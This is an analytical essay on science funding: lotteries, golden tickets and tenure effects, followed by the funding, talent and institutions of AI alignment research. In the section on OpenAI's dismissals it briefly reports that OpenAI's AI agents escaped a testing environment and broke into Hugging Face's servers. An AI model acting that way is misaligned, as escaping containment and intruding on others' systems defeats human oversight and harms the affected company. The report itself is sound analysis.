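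The foundation announced a three-year trial of partial lotteries. According to Mesa in *Q&A*, an interview for The Scientist, the foundation hoped the lotteries would lead to more innovative research. In January 2026, Franzoni and Veugelers still described the effects of lotteries as being tested.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets each panel member fund one proposal per competition that the rest would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has used golden tickets since 2017, and the Volkswagen Foundation uses them in some of its competitions. They are meant to help controversial proposals, which may never get the broad agreement a panel needs even if one expert thinks they are brilliant.

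Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, distinguishes two versions of the ticket. In the first, reviewers use it before the meeting, free from group pressure, but may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway. They can avoid that in the second version by waiting until the discussion, but may then decide not to use the ticket after hearing that everyone else dislikes their favourite.

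Feliciani and three co-authors have also simulated how different decision rules would treat novel proposals. According to Franzoni and Veugelers, the simulations suggest that golden tickets, and in some cases partial lotteries, could reduce the penalty for novelty. Such simulations depend on assumptions about how reviewers would use their tickets, and they show who would get the money but not whether the research would succeed.

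Real tests will take a long time, because tickets rescue few projects. Suppose one panel's tickets rescue five proposals a year, and 10% of those produce a top 1% paper, compared with 5% of ordinary winners. A standard test would need about 430 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. One panel would take 86 years to rescue that many, and a funder with ten such panels would take almost nine.

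Wang looked for a quicker answer in papers that a computer science conference had rejected. Over two years, choosing papers by their average or highest score did better than a lottery at all four budgets tested. Wang concludes that a funder with some extra money should support the runners-up rather than hand out golden tickets. The result is evidence that reviewers' scores contain useful information that a lottery doesn't use. But the papers were already finished, so their reviewers faced less uncertainty than a grant panel does, and two years is too short for much novel work to be recognised.

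*Silicon Reviewers* (2026) proposes training AI agents on past reviews to imitate expert panels, then testing golden tickets and lotteries on them. This would be cheaper than experimenting with real grants, but agents that accurately reproduce past panels may not predict how people behave when the rules change.

### Scoring value and likelihood separately

Another reform keeps the review panel but changes the form reviewers fill in, so that a single score no longer hides a long shot. Bento and co-investigators registered a field experiment to test an alternative form on 133 proposals and 532 reviews (*Bias in Grant Peer Review*, 2025).

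Three reviewers of each proposal use the funder's normal form. The fourth first lists the project's possible outcomes, rates the value of each from 0 to 10, and estimates its probability. The researchers then calculate

total expected utility = sum of (value × probability)

over the listed outcomes. Only after this can the fourth reviewer fill in the normal form, without changing the earlier answers. The researchers plan to rank the proposals both ways and compare which ones would fall above a hypothetical funding line.

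Suppose a reviewer thinks a project has a 5% chance of a breakthrough worth 10, the highest value the form allows, and a 60% chance of a useful method worth 3. Its score is 0.05 × 10 + 0.60 × 3 = 2.3. A safe project with an 80% chance of a result worth 4 scores higher, at 3.2. The form at least records that a breakthrough is possible, but capping values at 10 could still understate how valuable one would be.

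The design has other weaknesses. The last reviewer to enter the experiment always gets the new form, and people who respond late may be busier or less interested in the topic. The new ranking also relies on one reviewer per proposal, while the old one averages three, so individual opinions will affect the new one more. The registration, last updated in October 2025, contains no results. Even a clear difference between the rankings would not show which one picks better research.

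### Would scientists use more freedom?

Reforms to grant review can do little if scientists prefer safe projects. The best-known evidence that they don't is a survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants, which began by funding COVID-19 research in 2020. Azoulay and Greenblatt report that 78% said they would change their research if they had fewer constraints. The changes included pursuing more ambitious programmes, new topics, and hypotheses that other scientists thought unlikely.

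The question was hypothetical, and the respondents had all sought and received funding from an alternative to ordinary grants, so they may have been unusually unhappy with them. HHMI investigators actually got more freedom, but changed topics only somewhat more than the comparison group. Most scientists may want to change direction more than they would in practice, or may need more than one term to do it.

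Tenure gives some scientists similar security. Franzoni and Veugelers describe research by Franzoni and Rossi-Lamastra (2017) and by Tripodi and colleagues (2025), which found that scholars moved further from their earlier research and produced more novel work after getting tenure. This is probably because they can no longer lose their jobs over a failed project.

But tenure could change the timing of bold work more than the amount. Suppose a scientist would have started one bold project in year 4 and another in year 9, but postpones the first until after a tenure decision in year 7. A before-and-after comparison shows a rise from zero projects to two, although the total hasn't changed. The delay can still do harm, because the scientist has fewer years left to build on a success. Even with tenure, scientists still need grants to run a laboratory.

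Universities can also give their researchers freedom by funding them without an outside competition. Franzoni and Veugelers cite a study of Japan by Jian Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), which found that this internal funding more often supported creative research that combined fields. According to Veugelers and colleagues, the study also suggests that novel work by senior scientists and men fared better under competitive grants than novel work by junior scientists and women. Scientists may choose which money to use for which project, so the type of funding isn't necessarily the cause of these differences.

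### Agencies that bet on several approaches

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Germany's SPRIND take some of their methods from DARPA, the US defence research agency. These agencies start with a goal and can fund competing ways of reaching it. They can also begin with small sums and add more when a project meets a milestone.

Funders can try many more risky ideas on the same budget if they pay for a small test of each one first. If a full project costs 10, a budget of 100 pays for ten. If a first test costs 1 and only one idea in five passes and gets the remaining 9, the average cost per idea is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8, and the same budget covers about 35 ideas. This works only when a cheap early test exists. Franzoni and Veugelers think such tests are uncommon in the natural sciences, where much research needs expensive equipment from the start. Funding rival approaches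 is also less useful if they are all likely to fail for the same reason.

Staged funding has a drawback in Manso's theory as well. Early tests help a funder drop bad ideas, but a scientist whose money ends after a failed test has a reason to propose something safe. An agency can avoid this by choosing the risky approaches itself or by letting the scientist try another one.

ARIA and SPRIND are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on breakthroughs. Research on older agencies of this type offers limited guidance. Wang notes that studies of ARPA-E, the US energy version, have examined short-term project performance. Franzoni and Veugelers say we still need to learn how programme officers at such agencies choose projects and decide when to stop them. The experience of SGER suggests that these decisions depend heavily on what happens to officers whose projects fail.

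### Changes announced in 2025 and 2026

NIH made the largest recent changes, though not primarily to fund bolder work. It now pays for more of a grant's later years in advance, which gives some scientists greater certainty but temporarily leaves less money for new awards.

Suppose a funder has 100 units of money a year and starts 20 five-year grants annually, each costing 1 unit a year. If it switches to paying for new grants entirely in advance, the old grants still take 80 units in the first year, and the remaining 20 pay for only four new grants at 5 units each. The number of new grants then rises to 8, 12 and 16 before returning to 20 in the fifth year. By then, 40 scientists have missed out on grants. NIH has moved only part of its awards to advance payment, so its number of new grants should fall less, but scientists whose funding runs out during the transition may not be able to wait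 for it to recover. Advance payment also doesn't by itself make a grant longer or let its holder change direction.

NIH's directors have also gained more discretion since the agency dropped paylines in January 2026. They could use it to support projects that divided a panel, but could equally use it for political priorities or research that promises quick results. Franzoni and Veugelers see tighter public budgets and a growing emphasis on national priorities, and they warn that budget cuts make bold research especially dangerous for scientists who have to raise the money for their own salaries.

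NSF's plans are closer to a real test. In September 2026 it announced an Office of Metascience to study how science works, and Wang reports that NSF's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposes trials of golden tickets. If NSF gives the tickets to randomly chosen panels, it could learn within a few years whether they change who gets funded. Finding out whether the extra projects produce important discoveries would probably take until well into the 2030s.

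## 2014 to 2026: who pays for alignment research and who sets its direction

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, to avoid harmful side effects and to keep the systems under human oversight, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). For example, some researchers test whether a model behaves differently when it seems to detect a test, while others look for mathematical guarantees about what a training method will produce. Private donors and AI companies pay for most of the work, and review panels like NIH's control very little of the money. A few of these donors and companies are large enough to influence what everyone else does.

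### From a few donors to a billion dollars a year

The early money came from a few rich people. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. By then Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had also begun making AI grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending on AI safety at about $9 million in 2017. AI safety includes policy, security and training as well as alignment research, but funders rarely report alignment separately.

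Depending on so few donors was risky. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025. In November 2022 FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, went bankrupt, and many recipients of the fund's later grants had to return the money.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has grown quickly since then. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). The foundation expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure.

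The survey gives a much lower 2024 figure for Coefficient, $63.6 million out of $111.2 million from all the funders it covers. The survey probably uses a narrower definition, and some grants reach the public database late. Comparing the old surveys with the new totals therefore exaggerates the growth. Coefficient's own figures only doubled in a year, but going from the survey's $63.6 million to Coefficient's $351 million would imply a more than fivefold rise.

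### One funder with more than half the money

The fullest list of current funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online grants platform, which last updated it on November 1. The table gives the bulletin's estimates in millions of dollars.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |
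| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A Swiss nonprofit's own funds |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | More than a dozen donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others |
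| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Several donors |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Coefficient and others |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | Jan Beckers, a German investor |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donors who use the platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | Donations |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient's share falls from about 72% in 2025 (409 of 566) to 54% in 2026 (1,000 of 1,852). Funding seems to be getting less concentrated even though Coefficient is giving more than twice as much.

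Much of that change depends on money that funders have only said they will give. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and if its money is excluded, Coefficient's expected share is 62%. Some of the funders also share donors. Moskovitz provided $29 million of SFF's main round in 2026 and planned to give about $5 million to Lightcone's first round. Adding those sums to Coefficient's funding raises the share from 54% to 56%.

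Manifund warns that its figures are often best guesses and that it counts some money twice, such as Coefficient's grants to BlueDot. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million gives a share of 69%, so these problems make little difference to the result.

Leaving out the AI companies makes a much bigger difference. The survey estimated their spending on safety teams at about $32 million a year, but it assumed each of four companies had 5 to 40 safety staff. OpenAI alone now reportedly has about 200. At the $600,000 per person the survey assumed for OpenAI, 200 people would cost $120 million a year, not counting any extra computing. Total company spending is probably several times the old estimate, which would make Coefficient's share of all alignment funding correspondingly smaller.

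Government programmes are small by comparison. NSF and Open Philanthropy put $20 million into a safety research programme for 2023 and 2024, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The UK's Alignment Project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also support the project, so even the public money is mixed with money from AI companies.

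### How the funders decide

Coefficient's staff choose its grants. A typical grant needs approval from the person who investigated it and one colleague, whereas NIH sends proposals to a panel and HHMI uses a jury of senior scientists. Coefficient's process can be very fast. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's new institute 12 days after first talking with him, while reviews took weeks at HHMI and months at NIH.

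Coefficient's staff also influence which projects exist. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post, they say they fund proposals, often in response to a published call, and renew past grants. They also plan new organisations and then look for someone to run them. They have moved towards creating organisations because nobody had sent good applications for many of the projects they wanted. This makes Coefficient more like ARIA, which starts with a goal, than like NIH or HHMI, which mostly leave the ideas to scientists.

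Coefficient's public lists include 232 grants for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Its grants range from $12,000 to the $160 million it approved in 2026 for Resolution, a new alignment organisation. The average R01-equivalent award is smaller, but it supports one laboratory's project, while Coefficient often supports a whole organisation.

Coefficient's large grants are fairly short. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. HHMI appointments last seven years. If Manso's theory is right, Coefficient's shorter grants may discourage slow, uncertain research. But Coefficient thinks AI could transform the world in three years, and it might reply that a seven-year plan would make little sense in that case.

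Coefficient also gives many of its grants for general support. The recipient can then change direction, as an HHMI investigator can.

Other funders divide the decision among more people. SFF uses 12 part-time recommenders for its main round. About 40 other people, called speculators, can each approve quick grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. As with a golden ticket, a speculator can approve a proposal without persuading a committee, but the proposal doesn't have to be rejected first. Manifund also gives budgets to individuals who choose the recipients, a practice called regranting.

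Established groups can still advise on grants. In 2026 SFF asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. One was FAR.AI, a research group. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists SFF among the group's main supporters. Scientists on NIH panels likewise judge people who may compete with them for money, although their scores influence funding decisions more than the opinions SFF requested.

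For newcomers, BlueDot is probably more important than its budget suggests. It had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, totalling about $9 million, and decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. But newcomers funded by BlueDot still depend on Coefficient, which gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years and in September handed it Coefficient's own programme for people changing careers. The new GTR fund comes closest to HHMI's approach because it supports people rather than set projects, but it asks for only a CV and a proposal of one to three pages.

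The Alignment Project selects grants more like NIH does. It shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, and expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals. It funded 60, or about 7% of applicants, a lower success rate than even NIH's in 2025. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists a range of £50,000 to £1 million per grant. AISI had planned a second round for summer 2026 but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

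An applicant with a bold proposal has to convince far fewer people at Coefficient than at NIH, and avoids the penalty that panel discussion seems to add. But if those few people dislike the proposal, the applicant may have nowhere else to find as much money. It is hard to know which effect is larger. Alignment funders have made far fewer grants than NIH, have no common scoring system, and mostly don't publish the proposals they reject, so nobody could easily repeat Azoulay and Greenblatt's study of caution with alignment grants.

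### The companies that own the models

AI companies are incumbents of another kind, because they employ many alignment researchers and own the systems those researchers want to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies produced only 383 of the papers, about a third, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each cited far more for this work than any of the universities.

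The one-third share covers only these 11 institutions, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole field works at companies. The citation gap is probably larger than reported, because the study's data omit an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Part of the gap may reflect interest in the companies' products, and citations don't show who had an idea first.

Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives have narrowed the research. Company papers concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release, and largely leave the study of bias to universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with a set of high-risk uses and harms after release, such as medical use and misinformation, but the figure for universities was only 6%. If university researchers neglect these topics almost as much, commercial incentives can't be the main reason for the neglect.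 Strauss and colleagues also blame a philosophy that puts extinction risks first, which has influenced private funders and universities as well as companies.

Safety staff are still a small part of these companies. A rough count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) puts them at about 3.4% of the workforce at four companies. The count doesn't define a safety role, so it could include anything from alignment research to content moderation.

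The companies probably get more influence from controlling access to their models than from the number of researchers they employ. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have full records of how people use their models, how the models fail and how they were trained. When the companies give academics access, they typically restrict what the academics can see and require approval before publication. A biologist who falls out with HHMI can do the same experiment with NIH money, but an alignment researcher with plenty of money still can't study an unreleased model without the owner's permission. In this respect alignment research is closer to particle physics, where researchers depend on a few shared machines.

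Companies also pay for some outside research. Their joint AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, chose one group of grantees from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund announced no new grantees in the first ten months of 2026 and seems to be winding down.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

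OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

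Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They say they stayed within their jobs and the company's norms, and they deny leaking a story to the press. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says the reason given was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had granted her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

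Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable so that humans can check it. According to the letter, he cleared this work with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published what its investigation found. Companies have good reasons to protect some information, but even if OpenAI's decision was justified, its researchers have much less job security than HHMI's, who could lose an appointment and still keep their university posts. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. A researcher who leaves a company this way presumably loses access to its unreleased models and internal data the same day.

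The letter also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals could change what researchers do even if OpenAI doesn't reject any projects, much as a star scientist may discourage outsiders without voting against them. The three are not neutral witnesses, and an anonymous survey of OpenAI's staff would be better evidence. The three also worry that the company will use their dismissals to restrict METR's access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Until a law or contract requires such access, outside researchers depend on OpenAI to keep its promise.

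### Would several large funders be better than one?

Critics of Coefficient's dominance compare it to the only buyer in a market. If nobody else can replace its money, one officer's judgement can decide whether an organisation survives, and any blind spot at Coefficient affects the whole field. Organisations have reportedly begun asking what Coefficient would think of their plans. One commenter on its recruitment post cites its early grant to OpenAI as a decision that looks bad in hindsight. The critics would rather have two funders of Coefficient's size than one twice as large.

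Many organisations do seem to depend on Coefficient. Its own staff write that some good grantees have funding gaps because they are looking for money from other funders, which is scarcer. Some groups do find it. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. It is much less clear that dependence on Coefficient has narrowed the research. Showing that would require finding approaches that Coefficient rejected and that later did well with other funding, and also counting the rejected approaches that failed.

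There are also good arguments for a single large funder. It needs fewer staff per dollar it gives, and it won't accidentally pay for the same work twice. Coefficient has made AI grants since 2015 and has private information about how they turned out. A new foundation would probably make worse decisions for its first few years, and might hire its staff from Coefficient.

Having many funders can also be dangerous if some projects do harm, because a harmful project needs only one backer. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of mistaking such a project for a good one. With a single funder, the chance that it gets money is 10%. With five funders who judge independently, it is

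1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. But having more funders also helps good ideas that look strange, by the same arithmetic. If each funder independently has a 20% chance of recognising such an idea, going from one funder to five raises its chance of support from 20% to about 67%.

In most of science, a bad grant mainly wastes money, so the benefit of extra funders should usually outweigh the risk of more bad grants. This is less clear for alignment research. A commenter on the 2025 funding survey worries that even interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could increase the danger from AI by making it more useful before anyone knows how to make it safe. Funders can reduce the risk by telling one another why they rejected a project, which is easier for five or ten large foundations than for hundreds of small ones. If funders all hire from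 the same community, they may not judge very independently anyway, and adding more of them would bring less risk but also fewer new ideas.

Alignment research may soon have more large funders, because many people expect founders and employees of AI companies to give away much of their new wealth. Researchers would then depend less on Coefficient, but more of their funding would come from people whose wealth depends on the companies the researchers study. Astralis already refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. According to Manifund, Coefficient and its main funder invest in some for-profit AI companies, but by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they have no financial interest in the policies they support.

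## 2026: are institutions or people the limit on alignment research?

More large funders would help alignment research only if there were capable people to fund. Some researchers think these people already exist, but the field doesn't hire them, funds them too briefly, or steers them towards work that is easy to judge. Others think hardly anyone can make progress on the central problems, so better institutions would change little.

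### Able people the field can't absorb

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS Research, which runs a selective fellowship for new alignment researchers. The interviewees described many talented junior researchers and too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality suffers, so organisations hire those who need hardly any supervision, even when they have money for more staff. Newcomers therefore struggle to get the experience that would let them work alone. Some larger organisations also had limits on staff numbers, which stopped them from hiring when they clearly had room to grow.

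The interviews suggest that newcomers have little time to prove themselves. Fellowship projects often last three months, which several organisations thought too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing research programme, although MATS thinks it may be more valuable to train people who start new ones. Someone with three months to impress an employer has good reason to pick an experiment that is sure to produce something.

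These are impressions from interviews, not measurements. MATS's main work is also training junior researchers, so it has a stake in how people understand the shortage.

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) explains how funders could unintentionally push a whole field towards easy work. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with its sensors, then realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy-related work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge their claims. He produces some modest results and keeps his funding. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't helped with any problem that matters for human survival, but funders can see that he has results more easily than they can judge whether those results are important.

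Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and funders renew only those with visible results. At each review, 10% of the people on hard problems have something to show, compared with 80% of the people on easy ones. After two reviews, the numbers left are

50 × 0.1² = 0.5 and 50 × 0.8² = 32

Nearly everyone who remains works on easy problems, even if the people who left were just as able. In Manso's theory, a single scientist also works on easy problems if the funder withdraws support after an early failure.

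Wentworth thinks AI companies face a similar temptation. If two experts disagree about how dangerous it is to race towards more powerful systems, a chief executive who wants to race will probably adopt the more convenient theory as company policy.

### Problems that few people can start on

Wentworth doesn't think more patient funders would be enough. Many newcomers, Wentworth says, turn away from a hard problem within seconds because they see nowhere to begin. In Wentworth's experience, physicists often do see a way in, and the ability and technical knowledge needed are roughly those of a "physics postdoc". Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, because these clubs mostly attract fairly typical science undergraduates.

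Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a problem that this school considers central. Soares expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour won't, so methods that worked on weaker systems would fail. Soares argues that most current research proposals neglect this problem. If Soares is right, thousands of competent studies of today's models might not help much.

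Researchers trying to make a model more capable can test it and see whether its score went up, so trial and error works well. No equally simple test shows whether a system will keep its goals after it becomes far more intelligent. Alignment researchers may therefore have to reason far ahead of the evidence, which fewer people can do.

If nobody alive is able enough, better recruitment won't help either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has suggested enhancing human intelligence. In an online discussion titled *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one commenter called genetic engineering the solution to alignment, provided there is time, and thought the technique could be five to eight years away. The children would then need about two decades to grow up, so the plan depends on AI development slowing considerably. The commenter also said that a promising project for this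 plan, which aimed to turn stem cells into embryos, had stalled for lack of $4 million to test its method on primates.

Wentworth's own remedy is largely institutional. Physicists are not especially rare, so the field could recruit them if they can do this work. Wentworth wants them to form a community mostly separate from the existing one, to encourage one another to work on the hard problems. Only the case for enhancement depends on the stronger claim that too few people anywhere have the ability.

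That stronger claim has little direct evidence, and Wentworth's is also hard to check. Wentworth mostly assumes that the field works on the wrong things, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. A later reviewer on the forum said Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows, and that choosing problems you can solve is often good judgement. Another reviewer found the account insightful, but thought that curious people with good taste could do great alignment work without aiming directly at the central problem. The AI researcher Leo Gao pointed out that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. If so, low average quality is weak evidence about whether alignment research will succeed.

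### Hiring figures that fit both explanations

The fullest review of hiring is *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), based on about three years of public posts and documents. It covers AI safety in general, including policy. Its author had been in the field for four months and warns that much of the information comes from a few organisations, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving. Each main finding has more than one plausible interpretation.

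| Finding | If institutions are the limit | If able people are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Many research fellowships accept under 3% of applications | Programmes turn away people who could do the work | Few applicants are good enough |
| Research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026 | The field trains people and then has no posts for them | Large numbers of beginners don't supply the rare ability that the hard problems need |
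| Senior researchers and mentors are scarce | Employers and funders have not helped enough juniors become senior | Few people ever become good enough to lead research |
| Only 30 to 60 people make grants in the field | Funders were slow to hire and train them | The job needs an unusual combination of skills |

The acceptance rate can understate an applicant's chance of getting into at least one programme, because people can apply to several. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten fellowships has a 1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 26% chance of getting into at least one. According to the review, many fellowships also leave places unfilled. That could mean that suitable applicants are scarce or that programmes are too selective.

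Programmes probably reject many good people. Even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later job performance, and staff at some programmes have thousands of applications to read. Suppose applicants' assessment scores and true ability both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. A programme that accepts the top 3% by score would then accept only about a fifth of the most able 3%. The other four-fifths may get in elsewhere, but some will give up. This is fairly good evidence that institutions are the limit, at least if more than a handful of applicants have the ability needed.

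MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, and 10% founded organisations in the field. If 80% of the fellows expected in 2026 did the same, the field would have to absorb 1,600 to 2,000 people in a year. At four per mentor, they would need 400 to 500 senior researchers who weren't already busy. Other fellowships probably place a smaller share of their graduates than MATS, and nobody seems to know how many mentors are available.

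Rapid growth in funding may alone explain the shortage of senior people. Coefficient's spending on AI safety was on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and no field can produce people with ten years' experience that quickly.

The number of grantmakers seems easier to change. Manifund expects the funders it lists to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, or roughly $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker. According to *Talent Constraints*, grantmakers leave promising projects unfunded because they have no time to investigate them. But Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient tripled its technical AI safety team over the same period, so suitable people were evidently available to fill the new positions.

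It is less clear whether they are as good as the people a slower search would find. A grantmaker told the review's author that funders often have to choose between someone inexperienced who shares their aims and someone experienced who doesn't, and that the inexperienced person is usually the better choice. Moving a senior researcher into grantmaking would take a mentor away from research. Easing one shortage can therefore worsen another, which makes it hard to identify a single binding constraint.

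### Do the life-science findings apply to alignment?

Most of the evidence about funding rules and dominant scientists comes from American biomedicine, a large and old field. Figures in the first study of star scientists' deaths imply a profession of around 200,000 people. Alignment has perhaps a few thousand researchers. Its small size should protect it from the crowding that Chu and Evans found in large fields, and newcomers have less to learn before they reach unsolved problems. But one mistaken approach may also take over more easily. Wentworth had hoped alignment would develop a shared paradigm, and now thinks it is settling on the wrong one.

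A small field can still recruit from outside. In the study of star scientists' deaths, the newcomers had already trained in other areas. Alignment can draw on machine learning, a far larger neighbouring field, and on the physicists Wentworth would like to recruit, so it shouldn't run out of possible entrants.

Alignment research also has prominent figures who could deter newcomers. The subfields in the death study were tiny, so a single topic in alignment is a closer match than the whole field. The stars in that study rarely had formal power over grants or journals, and in alignment they may not need it. Employers told MATS Research that an endorsement from a trusted colleague with an established reputation is better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. That preference is understandable when nobody has time to supervise a bad hire, but it means that newcomers who disagree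 with the established researchers, or have never met them, may struggle to get a job even if nobody has rejected their ideas. In biomedicine, the evidence that outsiders tend to avoid tight groups of collaborators was only suggestive, but the pattern seems likely to hold in alignment.

The evidence on review panels applies much less well. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied panels deciding whether to renew NIH grants, whereas a few staff members choose most alignment grants. Those staff could be more or less biased than the panels, or biased in the opposite direction. Fellowships are a closer match because their reviewers sort many applications quickly, much as European Research Council panels do in their first round.

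Alignment research is often cheap to start. A biologist needs a laboratory, but someone studying a public AI model may need only a computer and some paid access, and a theorist needs little more than a salary. HHMI's generous budgets would therefore matter less here, and a failed project should leave fewer expenses to cover and fewer staff to lay off. Research on unreleased models is the exception, because no grant can buy access if the owner refuses.

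The measure of success is the part of the life-science research that transfers least well to alignment. Azoulay and colleagues could count papers in the top 1% by citations, which most biologists would accept as an imperfect but meaningful measure. If longer grants doubled the number of highly cited alignment papers, Wentworth could argue that the field was producing twice as much easy work.

This also weakens the case for copying HHMI's terms. A funder that can't recognise success can offer the tolerance of early failure in Manso's best contract but not the reward for later success, and it may end up supporting people who will never succeed.

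### Long grants when time may be short

HHMI investigators took four or five years to pull ahead of comparable scientists. If alignment researchers took as long, funders who changed their terms in early 2027 would see the benefit in 2031 or 2032. Coefficient thinks AI could transform the world in about three years, in which case the benefit could come too late.

Short time also makes exploration less worthwhile under any funding rule. Take the earlier example of a scientist choosing between a known method and an untried one. With n years left and complete freedom to switch, the new method is worth trying if its chance of working is more than

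1 / (n + 1)

The threshold rises from 14% with six years left to 33% with two, because there is less time to use a discovery. A generous grant therefore doesn't lower it.

But the calculation assumes that the known method achieves something. If Wentworth and Soares are right that most current work doesn't address the central problems, trying a new method instead gives up almost no progress on them, and even a 2% chance of success is worth taking with a year left. So people who agree about how soon powerful AI will arrive can still disagree about whether to fund long shots if they disagree about how useful current methods are.

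Longer grants might be reasonable even for a funder who expects AI to advance quickly but isn't sure. For their first three years, HHMI investigators published at about the same rate as the comparison group. In alignment, the same pattern would mean that a long grant loses little research if AI advances quickly and gains a lot if it advances more slowly. The main drawback would be that the funder couldn't move the money when priorities changed.

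AI tools might also shorten the four or five years, since they speed up coding and experiments. But some HHMI investigators said they waited until their first renewal before trying something different. They waited because they were worried about their jobs, and faster experiments wouldn't remove that worry.

### AI as extra research labour

AI systems offer a partial test of the talent explanation because they quickly add a lot of research labour while much else about an organisation stays the same. If a shortage of labour is what limits progress, progress should speed up. If choosing the right problem is the harder part, the extra labour should mostly produce more research of the usual kind or a backlog of unchecked ideas.

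AI agents already supply a large amount of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. If the agents worked as well as people, that would quadruple the workforce. However, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

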